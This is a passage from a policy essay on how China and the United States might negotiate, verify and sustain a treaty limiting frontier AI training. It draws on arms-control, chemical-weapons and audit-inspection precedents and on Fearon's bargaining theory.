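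Much of this research comes from people who want an agreement, so its optimism calls for some caution. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a group concerned with the risk of human extinction, assess only what is technically possible and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be decisive. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole Council, so either government could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote against it.

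### China's record with inspectors

China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. These inspections follow rules that apply to all members and seldom involve anything Beijing considers vital.

China has been much less willing to accept inspections that single it out. In July 2021 it rejected the World Health Organization's plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. It is also suspicious of American monitoring technology. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. China would probably object on the same grounds to the checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe, unless Chinese engineers could examine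 them and American chips carried them too.

The closest precedent for the bargain comes from finance. For years Beijing refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors examined the audit files in Hong Kong. China had accepted inspection to keep its companies listed on American exchanges. Audit files are far less sensitive than frontier models, and only the American side carried out inspections, so the precedent shows only that Beijing's refusals can be negotiable.

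The Soviet Union changed its position too. Its objections to inspections on its soil held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts. By 1987 it had agreed to let American monitors at the gates of a missile plant examine the vehicles coming out, but not go inside. Joint guards at the gates of a data centre might be a first step for China as well, though they would see only the chips entering and leaving.

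### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

The American political scientist James Fearon described another obstacle in a 1998 article on international cooperation. When states expect a long relationship, they find it harder to reach an agreement, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms if the terms will last for decades. The same expectation helps them keep an agreement once they have made it, because a state that cheats has more future benefits to lose.

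Suppose a government loses 10 points by holding out for a year, but gets an even chance of terms worth an extra 4 points a year. If the deal would last two years, the expected gain from holding out is 4 points, so the government should settle now. If it would last 20 years, the expected gain is 40 points, so the government should wait. The other government can make the same calculation, and both may wait for a long time.

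China and the United States both have reasons to think waiting would improve their terms. If China believes it can catch up, it can expect a better bargain once it has. Many Americans want a larger lead before negotiations begin. If Fearon's argument holds, states would bargain very hard over the thresholds, chip rules and Council membership in MIRI's draft because it has no end date.

The usual remedy is a shorter or more flexible agreement. A three-year deal on training runs would be easier to reach than a permanent one, because neither side would have to live with a mistake for long. But it would give China a much less secure voice, since Washington could let the deal expire. China would want its veto to be permanent, which would make it harder to obtain.

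Fear of AI itself could weaken Fearon's effect. In the example, waiting becomes a mistake even for the 20-year deal if a year's delay means losing more than 40 points. Two governments that expected a serious accident within a year would have a strong reason to settle quickly, but a government that expected the accident to hurt mainly its rival would not.

### Leaving once ahead

Each government would also worry that the other might use the treaty to gain an advantage and then leave. Washington would fear China catching up under a ceiling and then withdrawing, and Beijing would fear American companies using their extra chips to pull ahead.

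China helped negotiate the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. That agreement was a political commitment. A treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate would have broader support, so a new president might find it politically harder to leave, but could still do so.

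MIRI's draft tries to make withdrawal pointless. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters within that time. Non-members would have no right to such clusters, and the state could still face protective actions. These rules might deter a small country, but a country with nuclear weapons could refuse to give up its chips, and few governments would bomb its data centres to enforce the clause.

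Physical arrangements would be more reliable than promises. If important computing clusters were in third countries, an option Scher and colleagues suggest, a state that left the treaty would immediately lose access to them. But neither power is likely to move its best computers abroad at present. Small steps, such as advance notice of training runs, avoid the problem because a state gains so little by abandoning them. A government that stopped giving notice would alarm the other side without getting any closer to a stronger model.

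### The seat without the limits

Sceptics suspect that China wants a voice in a treaty without accepting its limits. In its position papers, China asks for an equal part in writing the rules but proposes no threshold, and it has tended to endorse general texts and stay out of specific ones. On this view, China would use a seat on a council like MIRI's to hold back American laboratories, press for chips and block inspections of its own sites. Washington would give up some of its freedom to act and get very little Chinese restraint in return.

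The reply is that nobody has tested China by offering it equal terms. Amodei tied his slowdown to chip controls, and MIRI is a private institute that can't make offers on behalf of the United States. The Trump administration has offered a dialogue but no joint limits. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why China hasn't made such an offer itself, and the lack of a test is not evidence that China would accept limits.

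A small offer could test both views without waiting for a treaty. The two governments could promise to notify each other before any training run above, say, 10²⁶ calculations, on identical terms and with no transfer of chips. A Chinese refusal would support the sceptics, because the promise would demand little of China and recognize it as an equal. If China accepted, each side could then invite the other to inspect the gates and power supply of one data centre.

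Neither government seems ready to keep even that first promise. Delo's Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. In China, many of the best experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's strongest models. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible restrictions on releasing the most advanced models. Beijing may therefore be considering limits of its own, but it has not offered to include them in an agreement.
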